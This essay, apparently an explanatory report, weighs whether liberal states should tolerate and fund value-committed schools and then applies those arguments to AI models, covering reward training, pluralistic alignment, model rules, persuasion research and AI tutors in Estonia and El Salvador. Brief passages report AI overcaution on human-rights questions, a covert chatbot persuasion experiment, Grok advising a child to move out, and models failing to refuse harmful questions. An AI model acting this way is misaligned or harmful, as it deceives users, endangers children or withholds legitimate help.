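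Merry would require schools to develop pupils' autonomy and "reasonableness," a readiness to deal with others fairly and sensibly. Officials would regulate hiring and, in most subjects, the hours and content of lessons. They would leave religious instruction alone unless it promoted bigotry or sedition or harmed pupils, and in some cases they might have to close a school. He expects that fewer intolerant schools would survive and that some secular parents might start using religious schools. He concedes that religious schools may have reasons to distrust the state, and calls his proposal, for the moment, a kind of thought experiment.

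Ian MacMullen, in his 2007 book *Faith in Schools?*, also wants the state to fund every kind of school it permits, because otherwise rich parents can buy their way out of requirements that poorer parents have to accept. He would fund a broad range of religious primary schools, since he thinks a secure set of early values helps a child become independent later. He would require secondary schools, even private ones, to have pupils engage seriously with other religions, atheism and nonreligious ethics. This division by age fits Ebels-Duggan's view that the worry about neutral teaching is strongest for young children.

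Public money gives officials some leverage, because a school that depends on it will usually accept inspections. But parents who want to keep the outside world away from their children are the most likely to turn the money down. To reach those children, the state has to regulate schools it doesn't fund. Merry and MacMullen both accept this, but it means they rely more on the state's general power over schooling than on its power to attach conditions to grants.

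### Replies on behalf of parents

Galston doubts that children have a right to an open future. In his view, parents may pass on their convictions to their children and hope that those convictions last. But he accepts that a child's independent judgment should count for more as it develops, and that parents may not raise their children to be servile. For children whose convictions later change, he relies on their right to leave.

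Galston has been optimistic about how easily children can use this right. In his earlier book *Liberal Purposes*, which Brighouse quotes, he wrote that a liberal society makes it "virtually impossible for parents to seal their children off" from other ways of life, and that forbidden possibilities become especially tempting. The political theorist Shelley Burtt, whom Brighouse also answers, makes a similar point about young people who leave the Amish, a Christian group that lives apart from much of modern life.

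Burtt accepts that children need to become autonomous, but thinks they first need a consistent moral upbringing, which a school can undermine by contradicting their parents. She adds that some religious lives may be possible only for people who were not exposed to secular alternatives too early or too insistently. If so, a policy of exposing children to these alternatives to give them more options could make such a life unavailable to some of them.

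Brighouse replies that the number of people who leave a faith shows how easy it is to leave, not how they decided to. A teenager who leaves because advertisements made the outside world look exciting has not reasoned her way out. He wants her to be able to judge the life that tempts her as well as the one she is leaving. He also doubts that faith needs so much protection, since many adults from secular homes convert to demanding religions. He admits that he cannot decisively refute Burtt. Her argument is much more convincing for small children, whom MacMullen would also let schools bring up in one tradition, than for teenagers.

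Ebels-Duggan asks, in *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, whether autonomy can mean anything valuable that a committed school can't provide. If it means thinking carefully about one's values, a committed school can teach it. If it means choosing all of one's values from a neutral standpoint, nobody can do it, because people need some values to choose by. Eamonn Callan and other defenders of autonomy want something in between, where pupils consider other ways of life as ones they might adopt. Ebels-Duggan replies that a good education may leave an adult unable to see racism as a real option for herself, and that this is no loss. So children may reasonably grow up with some convictions they will never reconsider. People disagree about which convictions these should be, but every school steers children toward some view, so she does not think this alone makes a school objectionable.

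She gives a related answer to the fear that committed schools teach contempt for outsiders. Political liberals believe that citizens can respect each other while thinking each other's religions false, so they can hardly deny that a school can teach this respect. A teacher who openly holds one view may teach it better, because pupils can watch him treat a belief fairly when they know he rejects it.

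The reply about contempt is persuasive, at least for schools run by people who want to cooperate with outsiders. The racism example helps her less, because no child would live better by becoming a racist, whereas a child raised as a Calvinist might live better as a Buddhist or an atheist. Brighouse's argument depends on that possibility. It requires children to practice comparing ways of life, but not from a neutral standpoint.

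A school that teaches one faith or philosophy as true could still give pupils practice in thinking for themselves. A Catholic school could teach logic and other religions, assign memoirs by people who lost their faith, and invite an atheist to speak, while still telling its pupils that Catholicism is true. The autonomy objection is therefore strong against schools that shelter pupils from other views, but it gives a legislature little reason to refuse to fund committed schools that meet standards like Brighouse's or MacMullen's.

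### Leaving school at fourteen

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), one of the cases Galston starts from in defending private associations, raises the question of how real the right to leave is for someone with little schooling. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three fathers, two from the Old Order Amish and one from a related Mennonite church, kept their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, at home after eighth grade. They believed high school would endanger the children's salvation and draw them away from a farming community. A local court fined each father $5, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in their favor.

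Chief Justice Burger was impressed that the Amish had supported themselves for centuries, and he saw no evidence that people who left the community became burdens on society. This addresses the state's worry about welfare costs, but not what those people were able to become. Justice White agreed with the result, but noted that some Amish children might want to be nuclear physicists, ballet dancers or historians, and would need formal training. He accepted the exemption partly because the Amish and the state disagreed about only a couple of years of schooling.

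Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified about her own wishes. He thought the others should have a say before the Court let their parents decide. Burger answered that Wisconsin had never claimed the fathers were keeping the children home against their will.

Suppose a nineteen-year-old Amish woman who left school after eighth grade now wants a different life. Her situation easily meets the two conditions for a right of exit that Galston proposed in 2005, because nobody stops her from leaving and nobody has brainwashed her. She also has a chance to decide, because the Amish baptize adults, and people who leave before baptism generally avoid the shunning that baptized members face.

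The four conditions in *Liberal Pluralism* are harder to meet. She knows something about other ways of life from neighbors and shops, but has had little practice in assessing them. If she leaves, she may lose the daily company of nearly everyone she loves, so it is uncertain whether she is psychologically able to go. She can read, do arithmetic and keep house, which is enough for some jobs, but she would need years of study to become a nurse. She can take a high school equivalency test as an adult, so she can undo her parents' decision, but the burden of doing so falls on her.

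By most estimates, more than four in five Amish young people join the church. As Brighouse's reply to Burtt suggests, the figure doesn't show how many of them chose the life and how many saw no alternative. Compulsory high school might not give them many more options. Feinberg himself allowed that two more years of ordinary schooling might open few careers to an Amish teenager, because the rest of her upbringing has much more influence on what she can do.

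The case also shows that a right to leave has to work differently for children. An adult who dislikes her community can leave, but a child's parents decide where she lives and which school she attends. A child's right to leave can only be a claim that adults will not destroy her ability to leave later, which is one of Feinberg's rights in trust. Galston can doubt that children have a right to an open future, but he still needs a smaller version of it. So his disagreement with Feinberg is about how many possibilities should remain open to a person at eighteen.

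One could agree with the Court and still refuse to fund a school that stopped teaching children at fourteen, because such a school would fail the standards that Berner, Merry and MacMullen set.

### Forming citizens

Macedo's objection would remain even if every child could leave. He thinks a liberal democracy must deliberately form good citizens. People do not automatically learn to tolerate their opponents or accept laws they voted against, and he doubts that families and churches will always teach them to. He values the common school partly because it brings children of different faiths together.

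Galston agrees that the state may teach tolerance, but thinks democracy needs fairly little else from its citizens. Gutmann thinks that, beyond tolerance and peaceful coexistence, citizens owe each other enough respect to take each other's ideas seriously. She thinks this takes almost the same skills as examining one's own life. If she is right, schools can't prepare children fully for citizenship without also making them more autonomous.

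Some evidence suggests that civic education can change people's religion, as devout parents fear. *Institutions, Education, and Religious Change* (2026) examines Colombia, where schools taught religious pluralism after the country adopted a new constitution in 1991. The researchers conclude that this teaching weakened Catholicism's dominance and made room for other denominations and, unevenly, for secular identities, without making people less religious overall. They can't fully separate the effect of schooling from the rapid growth of Protestant churches in the 1990s. But the finding supports Macedo's concession that evenhanded teaching can make it harder for parents to pass on their faith.

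Brighouse raises a problem for everyone who wants schools to form loyal citizens. Liberals think a state should seek its citizens' free consent, but if the state has trained them from childhood to give it, their consent is much weaker evidence that they have good reason to accept its rule. He compares this training to putting a "loyalty drug" in the water supply. His clearest target is Galston, who wrote in *Liberal Purposes* that civic education needs "a nobler, moralizing history" with a pantheon of heroes, even though rigorous research would probably support a more complicated story. The recommendation is surprising because Galston is so wary of state influence over people's convictions.

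Gutmann makes the good reply that children must learn to be repelled by bigotry before they can appreciate the arguments against it. Brighouse accepts that some values must come first, but he thinks schools should later teach pupils to scrutinize those values, including by studying ideologies that reject liberalism. Macedo could probably agree, though a state that follows Brighouse's advice has less control over what its pupils end up believing.

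As Macedo told Galston, Catholic schools are too easy a case, because they may serve civic ends better than public schools do. Macedo's objection therefore counts only against schools that serve those ends worse, and a legislature needs evidence to identify them.

### Do private schools produce worse citizens?

Shakeel and colleagues (2024), in *The Public Purposes of Private Education*, combined the results of 57 studies, 46 of them from the United States, that compared private with government-run schooling. The studies measured political tolerance, political participation, civic knowledge and skills, and volunteering and community ties. On average, private schooling was associated with civic scores 0.055 standard deviations higher, about the difference between the 50th and 52nd percentiles. Of the 531 results, 168 favored private schools, 43 favored public schools, and 320 showed no clear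 difference.

The average for political tolerance was higher, at 0.12. But where the researchers could identify religious schools, the effect of those schools on tolerance was almost exactly zero. This result doesn't support the fear that religious schools generally teach intolerance, nor does it show that they teach tolerance better than public schools.

Most of these studies can't show whether the schools caused the difference. Parents who choose private schools may already be more likely to vote and volunteer, and may pass these habits on at home. Only seven of the 40 datasets came from experiments or designs that approximate them. Among those seven, the average advantage shrank to 0.019, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Results from before 1998 averaged 0.254, while later results averaged 0.036. Articles in peer-reviewed journals reported smaller advantages than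 other publications.

Shakeel and colleagues suspect that journals may be biased against findings that favor private schools, though they have no data to test this. Research design made no significant difference to the results when they analyzed the studies' features together. The results weakly support the claim that private schools produce better citizens, and don't support the claim that they generally produce worse ones.

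EdChoice's *The 123s of School Choice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about American school choice programs. EdChoice, an advocacy group founded by Milton and Rose Friedman, lists 11 civic studies, of which six found a benefit, five found no visible effect and none found harm. It counts a study as positive if even one subgroup of pupils benefited, so the six positive results are weaker evidence than they seem, but the same rule would have counted harm to any subgroup. Some of these studies probably also appear in the meta-analysis, so the two sources are not independent.

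A later study from Chile is less favorable to private schools. *Determinants of Trust* (Araya and González-Vicente, 2025) analyzed a game that almost 3,000 fourth graders played in 135 schools. Each child had ten virtual flags, which could help them win a book, and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game doubled the pool and shared it out equally. In a class of 25, a child got back less than a tenth of a flag for each flag they contributed, but if everyone contributed all ten, each child would end up with twenty. The children decided once for a pool within their own class and once for a pool shared with a class from a different school.

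Children in Chile's municipal schools showed more trust than children in its state-subsidized private schools. Because the state funds both kinds of school, the comparison is closer to educational pluralism than most American ones. But the researchers did not assign children to schools at random, and they used schools that already had a particular mathematics platform. Children may also have contributed flags out of generosity as much as trust. The result is a reason to be cautious about applying American findings to a country with a different system, but it doesn't show that subsidized private schools make children less trusting.

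Macedo was worried about particular schools, which can't be identified from an average. The political scientist David Campbell found lower tolerance among pupils at non-Catholic religious schools, a finding Westheimer raised against Berner. It could be correct even if religious schools as a whole do no harm. Shakeel and colleagues also warn that the private school advantage could disappear or reverse as a wider range of families uses private schools.

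The measures in the meta-analysis also barely address the autonomy objection. A graduate of a sheltered school might vote, volunteer and know the Constitution well, yet be unable to imagine living differently from her parents. To settle the disagreement between Brighouse and Burtt, researchers would have to follow such pupils into adulthood and learn how they decided to stay in their communities or leave. Even then, people would disagree about how much independence parents owe their children.

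Shakeel and colleagues conclude that educational pluralism "seems to be a boon" for civic outcomes. But they mostly compared pupils in different schools, not countries or districts with different systems. Swift argues that when some parents choose separate schools, all children miss the benefits of learning together, and comparisons between pupils could miss this harm. Suppose religious families leave the common schools, and the remaining pupils become slightly less tolerant because they meet fewer people unlike themselves, while the pupils who left do not change. Researchers comparing the two groups would find a private school advantage, although nobody had become more tolerant. To detect the harm, they would have to follow every child in a district before and after the state began funding other schools.

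## Does the same reasoning support tolerating AI models with different values?

Most of the philosophers who argued about these schools wrote before chatbots could answer moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to be a soldier. Chatbots' answers depend on choices their developers have made, so a state that permits schools with different values may also have to decide whether to permit AI models with different values. The arguments about neutrality and living by one's convictions apply to AI models fairly easily, but the arguments that depend on children and compulsory attendance do not.

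### How a chatbot comes to carry values

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing, in which some opinions appear more often than others. Developers then train the model further on human ratings, usually by having raters pick the better of two answers to the same question. They use many such choices to build a reward model, a second program that scores answers, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score well.

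Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, gives the standard formula connecting scores to choices. In its simplest form, the probability that a rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ is

$$\Pr(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R(i)}}{e^{R(i)} + e^{R(j)}}$$

where $R$ is the score. Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer an answer that treats the army as an ordinary career, and the other 20, all pacifists, prefer an answer that calls soldiering wrong. The formula fits these choices when the first answer scores about 1.4 higher. A chatbot that developers have trained hard to get high scores will then give the majority's answer nearly every time, not 80 percent of the time. The developers need not have any opinion about pacifism for this to happen. Freedman cites a proof that pooling ratings in this way amounts to an election under the Borda count, a rule that gives each option points according to how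 highly each voter ranks it and that can give minorities too little weight.

It also matters whose ratings the developers use. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters disagreed about 85 percent of the answers, and men judged the same answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained separate versions of seven fairly small models on different groups' ratings. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores about 3.5 points lower than training on men's, and training on liberals' ratings produced emotional awareness scores about 5 points higher than training on conservatives'.

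These differences are small, and the researchers measured only two qualities, neither of which is a political or religious view. The technical choice of how to combine conflicting ratings changed the models more than swapping women's ratings for men's. Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 24 points, while keeping only the majority's verdict on each answer cut it by 16.

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganized the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI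 rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

AI companies guide their models in different ways. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

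### The argument for toleration

With AI models in place of schools, the pluralist argument goes roughly like this:

1. No AI model can be neutral among ways of life.
2. So a state that made every model carry the same values would be imposing one view of how to live.
3. A liberal state may not impose one view of how to live without a weighty reason.
4. People who build or use a model based on their own convictions are living by those convictions.
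5. So the state should permit models with different values unless it has a weighty reason not to.

Galston supplies the third premise, though he was thinking of churches, families and associations. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues for something close to the first premise, but only about political viewpoints. It also calls for a greater variety of models, which is close to the conclusion. The second and fourth premises are inferences from the debate about schools.

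### Is a neutral model possible?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favoring some viewpoints over others. They argue that a moderate answer is itself a political position, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Declining to answer tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality reflects values such as tolerance and civility. Neutrality is also hard to achieve in practice because the training text and the raters are both biased. Chatbots' answers also vary partly by chance, so one that was neutral on average could still lean one way in a given conversation.

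Ebels-Duggan's point that people disagree about which questions are still open applies to chatbots as well as schools. Fisher and colleagues faced this problem when they turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions and decided that a chatbot should simply answer them, because no balancing was needed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models they tested, offered several viewpoints on 69 percent of these questions and avoided another 17 percent, which the researchers counted as too cautious. Most people would probably agree with them, but someone who rejects a right in the Declaration would say that the researchers had treated an open question as settled. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of ideal answers was subjective.

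Ebels-Duggan's worry that young children will mistake evenhandedness for approval applies less well to AI models. An adult who reads that some people think fighting is always wrong is much less likely to take this as an endorsement, so a careful chatbot can get closer to neutrality with adults than a teacher can with six-year-olds.

How close a model comes to neutrality depends partly on its developer. When Fisher and colleagues asked political opinion questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several reasonable views 99 percent of the time, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side in about a fifth of its answers. Newer models have replaced both, but the gap shows that neutrality comes in degrees. The researchers recommend approximating it, and they describe the drawbacks of each method. Refusing political questions could keep members of a minority from learning their rights, and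 presenting every side can make a weak view look as credible as a strong one.

OpenAI wants something like a neutral school. It explains in *Our approach to the model spec* that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." But its rules still express a view. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which the model should help people reflect on what they want without deciding for them. This sounds a good deal like Mill, and a monk who has promised to obey his abbot may not want a machine that invites him to think again. The passage does leave room for him, because it mentions a person's "deeper commitments" as something that reflection can serve.

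The first premise therefore holds in a modest form. No model is perfectly neutral, though some are much closer to neutral than others. This is enough to support the second premise, because even a law requiring every model to be neutral would need an official list of the questions that count as open.

### Can one adjustable model serve everybody?

A teacher has to give one lesson to a whole class, but a chatbot has a separate conversation with each user. Perhaps a single model could give a Quaker a pacifist answer and a Catholic a Catholic one. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who try to make AI systems reflect many people's values instead of a single set, have studied this possibility. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three forms that later researchers have widely adopted:

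- *Overton pluralism:* the model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window," the range of ideas the public will tolerate. On soldiering, the model would set out both the pacifist view and its rivals.
- *Steerable pluralism:* the model answers faithfully from whatever perspective someone specifies, such as a religion or a school of philosophy.
- *Distributional pluralism:* the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If a fifth of the population is pacifist, a fifth of its answers are pacifist.

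A distributionally pluralistic model is useful for predicting survey results but would make a poor adviser, since a Quaker who asked it about the army would get her own tradition's answer one time in five. An Overton-pluralistic model resembles the neutral school, and somebody has to decide which answers it should include. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or if large parts of the population agree with it. A tiny faith's answers might meet neither condition.

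Steerable pluralism is more promising. Like a school committed to a particular worldview, a steerable model could teach from that worldview on request, and it would help the small minorities that school choice serves badly. Ten Mennonite children are too few to fill a school, but a model could be steered to their views however few people share them. One user could also get Catholic answers without disturbing an atheist neighbor, whereas prayers in a shared classroom would disturb an atheist classmate.

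Current models are not especially good at adopting other people's judgments. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) found that the usual ways of training models to follow instructions make them worse at it, though a new training method improved both abilities. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports a similar loss and found that a narrow round of further training restored much of the ability. The weakness may therefore be temporary.

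It is harder to tell whether a model has represented a group correctly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that compares the model's answers with those of real members of the group:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two sets of answers are, $P_H^g$ is the group's own answers, $P_0$ is the model's ordinary answers, and $P_{s=g}$ is its answers when told to represent the group. Suppose the model's ordinary answers are 0.30 away from those of American Catholics, and its "Catholic" answers are 0.20 away. Then $\Delta_g$ is 0.10, so steering closed a third of the gap. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering can also flatten a complicated tradition into a stereotype. A recent convert, who has the most to learn from such a model, would be among the least likely to notice the stereotype.

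For many religious groups, the larger problem is the developer's control over the model. Developers have to choose which perspectives a model may adopt, and Sorensen and colleagues expect them to exclude some, such as hateful ones. A steerable model is like a school district that offers Catholic, Quaker and secular classrooms but hires all the teachers itself, and a bishop could reasonably prefer to run his own school. The developer also chooses how the model answers people who never specify a perspective, probably most users.

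Freedman proposes a system that generates several possible answers to a question. A "jury" of reward models, each fitted to one person's preferences, ranks the answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. This makes explicit the vote that is implicit in ordinary training, and her experiments show that changing the jury or the voting rule can change the result. But everyone still gets the same answer, just as all students get the same textbook when an elected school board chooses it.

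Freedman also worries about value lock-in. She imagines researchers building a powerful AI in 1956, giving it the values of their time, and putting it to work everywhere. Its values would seem repressive today, and its continued use would make them harder to change. She proposes updating the jury periodically. Having several independent models would be another safeguard, since a mistake that one developer locked in would not affect the others.

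An adjustable model would reduce the need for separate models without giving the state a reason to forbid them. Fisher and colleagues call the alternative "neutrality through diversity," in which many models with different biases coexist and users compare them or choose among them. This works better for chatbots than for schools, because a child attends one school at a time, while an adult can ask three chatbots the same question in a few minutes. Fisher and colleagues think this diversity does not yet exist, since most models lean liberal. They think it would require developers to disclose their models' biases, and they suggest something like the nutrition label on food.

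### May a church build its own model?

Galston's principle of accommodation applies most clearly when the state wants to stop people from doing something. A church that publishes a catechism, trains teachers and answers parishioners' questions is exercising expressive liberty, and it would be odd if it lost that protection by answering the questions with software. Magisterium AI, for example, is a chatbot launched in 2023 that answers from Catholic Church documents. The same reasoning would protect a model that a vegan group, a socialist party or an atheist society built on its own doctrine.

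Someone who rejects Galston's theory can still accept this conclusion, since Green is probably right that toleration does not need a pluralist defense. Fisher and colleagues add a legal reason from the United States, where the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals'. They cite a Supreme Court ruling on how platforms moderate content, but extending that ruling to everything a chatbot produces would require a further argument.

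China has the opposite policy. Since August 2023, it has required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold the "core socialist values," an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Chinese policy is more like permitting private schools but dictating their moral teaching than abolishing them, as Oregon tried to do in 1922.

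Lawmakers can usually avoid Galston's argument about estoppel, but it applies almost directly to a rule that names the values everyone's models must uphold. Chinese officials could reply that they are protecting social stability, not ranking ways of life. Galston would then ask them to show that a chatbot with other values endangers public order, which depends on how much chatbots influence people.

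A liberal state could still ask a doctrinal model to identify itself, much as *Pierce* left states free to inspect the private schools they had to permit. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 British policy issues on which earlier research had found AI persuasive. Telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its estimated influence on every issue, while a simple label had only a small effect. A church proud of its doctrine would lose little by announcing it. Disclosure is not a complete remedy, though. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can sway even users who know about the bias.

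State toleration also does not guarantee that such models will exist. A small church will probably build its chatbot on a large company's model, and the company may not allow it. Galston's political pluralism limits what the state may do to associations, but it doesn't entitle one association to use another's products.

### How much does a chatbot shape its users?

Schools matter so much in this debate because they shape children who did not choose them and cannot leave. Most chatbot users are adults who can close the window or try a competitor. Still, a chatbot might shape people gradually without their noticing.

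The best test of this worry so far is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

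Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. One openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers argue that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because they assigned people to openly persuasive conversations, which chatbots cannot force on anyone.

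Even open persuasion seems to fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI moved people's views by 12.9 points right after a conversation, compared with 7.3 for expert human persuaders. In a follow-up in September 2026, the AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. If the 21-point shift faded by the same proportion, about 3 points would remain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments and found none.

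This evidence is limited because the experiment covered one economic policy for eight weeks, while a school may teach a whole outlook for thirteen years. People may also hold their views on economic policy less stubbornly than their religion, or may rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. And a 1-point shift could decide a close election if millions of people used models that all leaned the same way. But that risk is a reason to favor variety, since the effects of models that lean in different directions would partly cancel out.

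For adults, then, there is little reason to think a doctrinal chatbot controls what its users believe. The same evidence weakens one argument for having such chatbots. If a covertly biased model barely changes anyone's mind, a devout adult loses little by using a mildly secular one, and her complaint is much less serious than that of a parent whose child must attend a secular school. The case for toleration still holds because it depends on people's freedom to build and use such models, whether or not they need them.

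The case is different for children if a public school assigns them an AI tutor, because the tutor would be part of their compulsory education and the arguments about neutral lessons would apply to it directly. The parents who won the right in *Mahmoud* to withdraw their children from storybooks would presumably want the same right for a tutor's answers about marriage.

Private chatbots could also make it harder for a child to leave her community, which would undercut Galston's optimism about exit. A chatbot that answered every question from the community's doctrine and left out all others could isolate children more completely than books alone could. The state's duty to protect a child's future ability to leave would then justify some rules about what such a chatbot may conceal from her, even if adults could use the same product freely.

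### Dangerous capabilities and disputed values

Galston allows the state to prevent great evils, including deadly epidemics. The state could forbid a model from helping someone make a dangerous pathogen without ranking any way of life, just as it could close the monastery school because its roof was about to collapse. Such a rule would also burden most groups very little, since a Catholic chatbot can refuse to explain how to make nerve gas and remain fully Catholic. It would be a real burden on a movement that believed all information should be free, but preventing mass death is a weighty enough reason to impose it.

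Applying Galston's limits to rules for privately built models gives results something like these:

| Rule | Reason the state could give | Acceptable to Galston? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help anyone make a pathogen | It prevents mass death | Yes |
| Tell users which doctrine the model follows | Users can judge its advice | Probably, since the burden is light |
| Do not encourage suicide | It protects life | Mostly, though people disagree about assisted dying |
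| Treat same-sex and opposite-sex marriage as equally good | One view of marriage is correct | No |
| Uphold official national values | It protects social stability | Only if the state shows a real threat |

Variety makes the safety rules more important. Fisher and colleagues warn that encouraging many kinds of model could also spread unsafe ones, and in their tests the models differed in safety as well as politics. GPT-4o refused all 30 highly harmful political questions, while Meta's Llama 3.3 failed to refuse 30 percent of them and R1 83 percent. A group that adapts an openly available model to its doctrine may also weaken the model's safeguards, even by accident. So the state has a reason to test the finished chatbot, whoever built the original, much as Friedman's officials would inspect every school that took vouchers.

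Safety and values are sometimes hard to separate. Men and women in the study by Ali and colleagues judged the toxicity of the same answers differently, even though toxicity sounds like a safety matter. A law against "toxic" answers would have to adopt somebody's standard, and it could forbid a chatbot to teach that a particular sexual relationship is sinful. A state that wants to regulate safety without settling moral disputes should name the particular injury it means to prevent.

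Suppose a church's chatbot tells a diabetic woman to rely on prayer instead of insulin. The state could require a warning, but it would need a stronger reason to ban the answer, because she is an adult and may refuse treatment. If the chatbot gives her the same advice about her diabetic son, the state may forbid it, because he could die without insulin and is too young to choose the belief for himself.

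## Does the same reasoning support paying for AI models with different values?

Allowing a church to build a chatbot doesn't necessarily oblige the state to fund it. The argument for funding diverse schools, and not just allowing them, relies on three facts: the law makes children attend, taxes pay mostly for one provider, and families who want something else face a large bill. Parents who can't pay that bill have the strongest claim of conscience. An adult choosing a chatbot is in a very different position.

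No law requires adults to use a chatbot, and many don't. The popular ones have free basic versions, and better versions cost around $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is 3 percent of what the Osmans pay in tuition. A Catholic who dislikes ChatGPT's advice about marriage can try a Catholic chatbot or ask a priest. Asking the state to pay for a better Catholic chatbot is like having the right to publish a newspaper and asking the state to buy the press.

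Her claim could grow stronger if people come to need AI to find work or deal with officials, because those who can't afford a good model will then be at a disadvantage. That would give the state a reason to help poor people get a capable model, which it could do by paying for whichever chatbot they prefer, but no reason to fund models because of their values.

The facts about schooling carry over much better when the state itself puts a model somewhere people can't easily avoid:

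| | Common school | Chatbot an adult picks | AI tutor in a public school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law make people use it? | Mostly, unless they find another school | No | In effect, if lessons depend on it |
| Do taxes favor one provider? | Yes | Rarely | Often |
| What does an alternative cost? | Thousands of dollars a year | Little or nothing | The price of leaving the school |

### Two national school programs

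Estonia's AI Leap program gives a chatbot to pupils in grades 10 and 11 at all 154 upper secondary schools. According to Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, teachers got commercial AI accounts in August 2025. Pupils got their own app in late January 2026, after a change in the law allowed schools to use AI in formal lessons. The pilot year costs €4 million, or about €160 for each pupil and teacher, and private companies pay half. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) describes plans for 38,000 more students to join in 2026, many of them in vocational schools.

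The Estonian government chose the model. Riin Saadjärv, the education ministry's head of education technology, told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that the government had negotiated with the French company Mistral, but Mistral's product was not ready. The pupils' app runs on OpenAI's ChatGPT Edu. According to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Estonian officials, university researchers and OpenAI adapted it together.

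The adaptation mostly reflects a view about learning. A pupil who asks for an essay on Greek gods first gets questions about what the essay is for. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for the app, such as whether it prompts pupils to catch their own mistakes and explain their reasoning. Liberals who value autonomy would like this, but few parents of any outlook would object to it in a history lesson. When pupils ask about war or marriage, the app presumably follows OpenAI's rules unless the Estonian team has changed them. Such subjects are likely to come up. Ivo Visak, who runs the program, says students treat AI tools like diaries and mix schoolwork with personal matters.

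Teachers and pupils decide how much to use the app. Fewer than two in five eligible pupils had activated an account by March 2026, so avoiding it is evidently easy for now. Apolitical describes no procedure for families that object, and the closest thing to one is data protection law. The Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate's *Lapse seadusliku esindaja nõusolek* (2025) advises schools to give parents a form for choosing which activities they consent to. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for handling a pupil's data, so the form does not give parents a general right to refuse the app.

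Parents would also find it hard to learn what the app teaches. The parents in *Mahmoud* could read the storybooks, but parents can't read a pupil's conversations with the app in advance. Estonian law treats those conversations as private correspondence, which teachers may not read without the pupil's consent. This rule is good for a seventeen-year-old who doubts her parents' faith and wants to ask about it. It also means that a school can't give parents the warnings about particular lessons that the Supreme Court required in Maryland.

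In December 2025, El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, and Elon Musk's company xAI announced a larger program to bring the company's chatbot, Grok, to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students within two years (xAI, 2025). Bukele was already remaking the schools to emphasize discipline and courtesy, and had banned "inclusive language," according to NDTV's *El Salvador To Deploy Musk's Grok In Over 5,000 Public Schools* (2025).

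El Salvador began using AI tutors before the deal. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) reports that the program began in ten schools in 2024 and was reaching 1,000 by October 2026. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) reports that 1,198 pupils in a 171-school pilot scored about the same on an international test as the average in Germany and Sweden. Bukele has cautioned against crediting the AI tutors alone, since other parts of the reform were under way at the same time.

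The government chose xAI as its partner, and xAI's announcement mentions no way for a family to decline, so a family that wanted to leave would have to find a private school. The World Bank supports the reform in grades 2 to 11, so many of the pupils are young enough to mistake a chatbot's opinion for a fact. Education Week reports a review that found the ordinary version of Grok unsafe for children. One user who complained about their parents got a reply telling them to move out. The version in Salvadoran classrooms may well be safer, but parents have to trust officials that it is.

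Other governments leave families more control. The Israeli Ministry of Education (2025) has a form for parents to approve their child's use of digital tools, including AI, though the ministry chooses the tools in the catalogue. Iceland has let several hundred teachers try Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude while keeping pupils off chatbots for now, according to an article republished by the National Education Policy Center.

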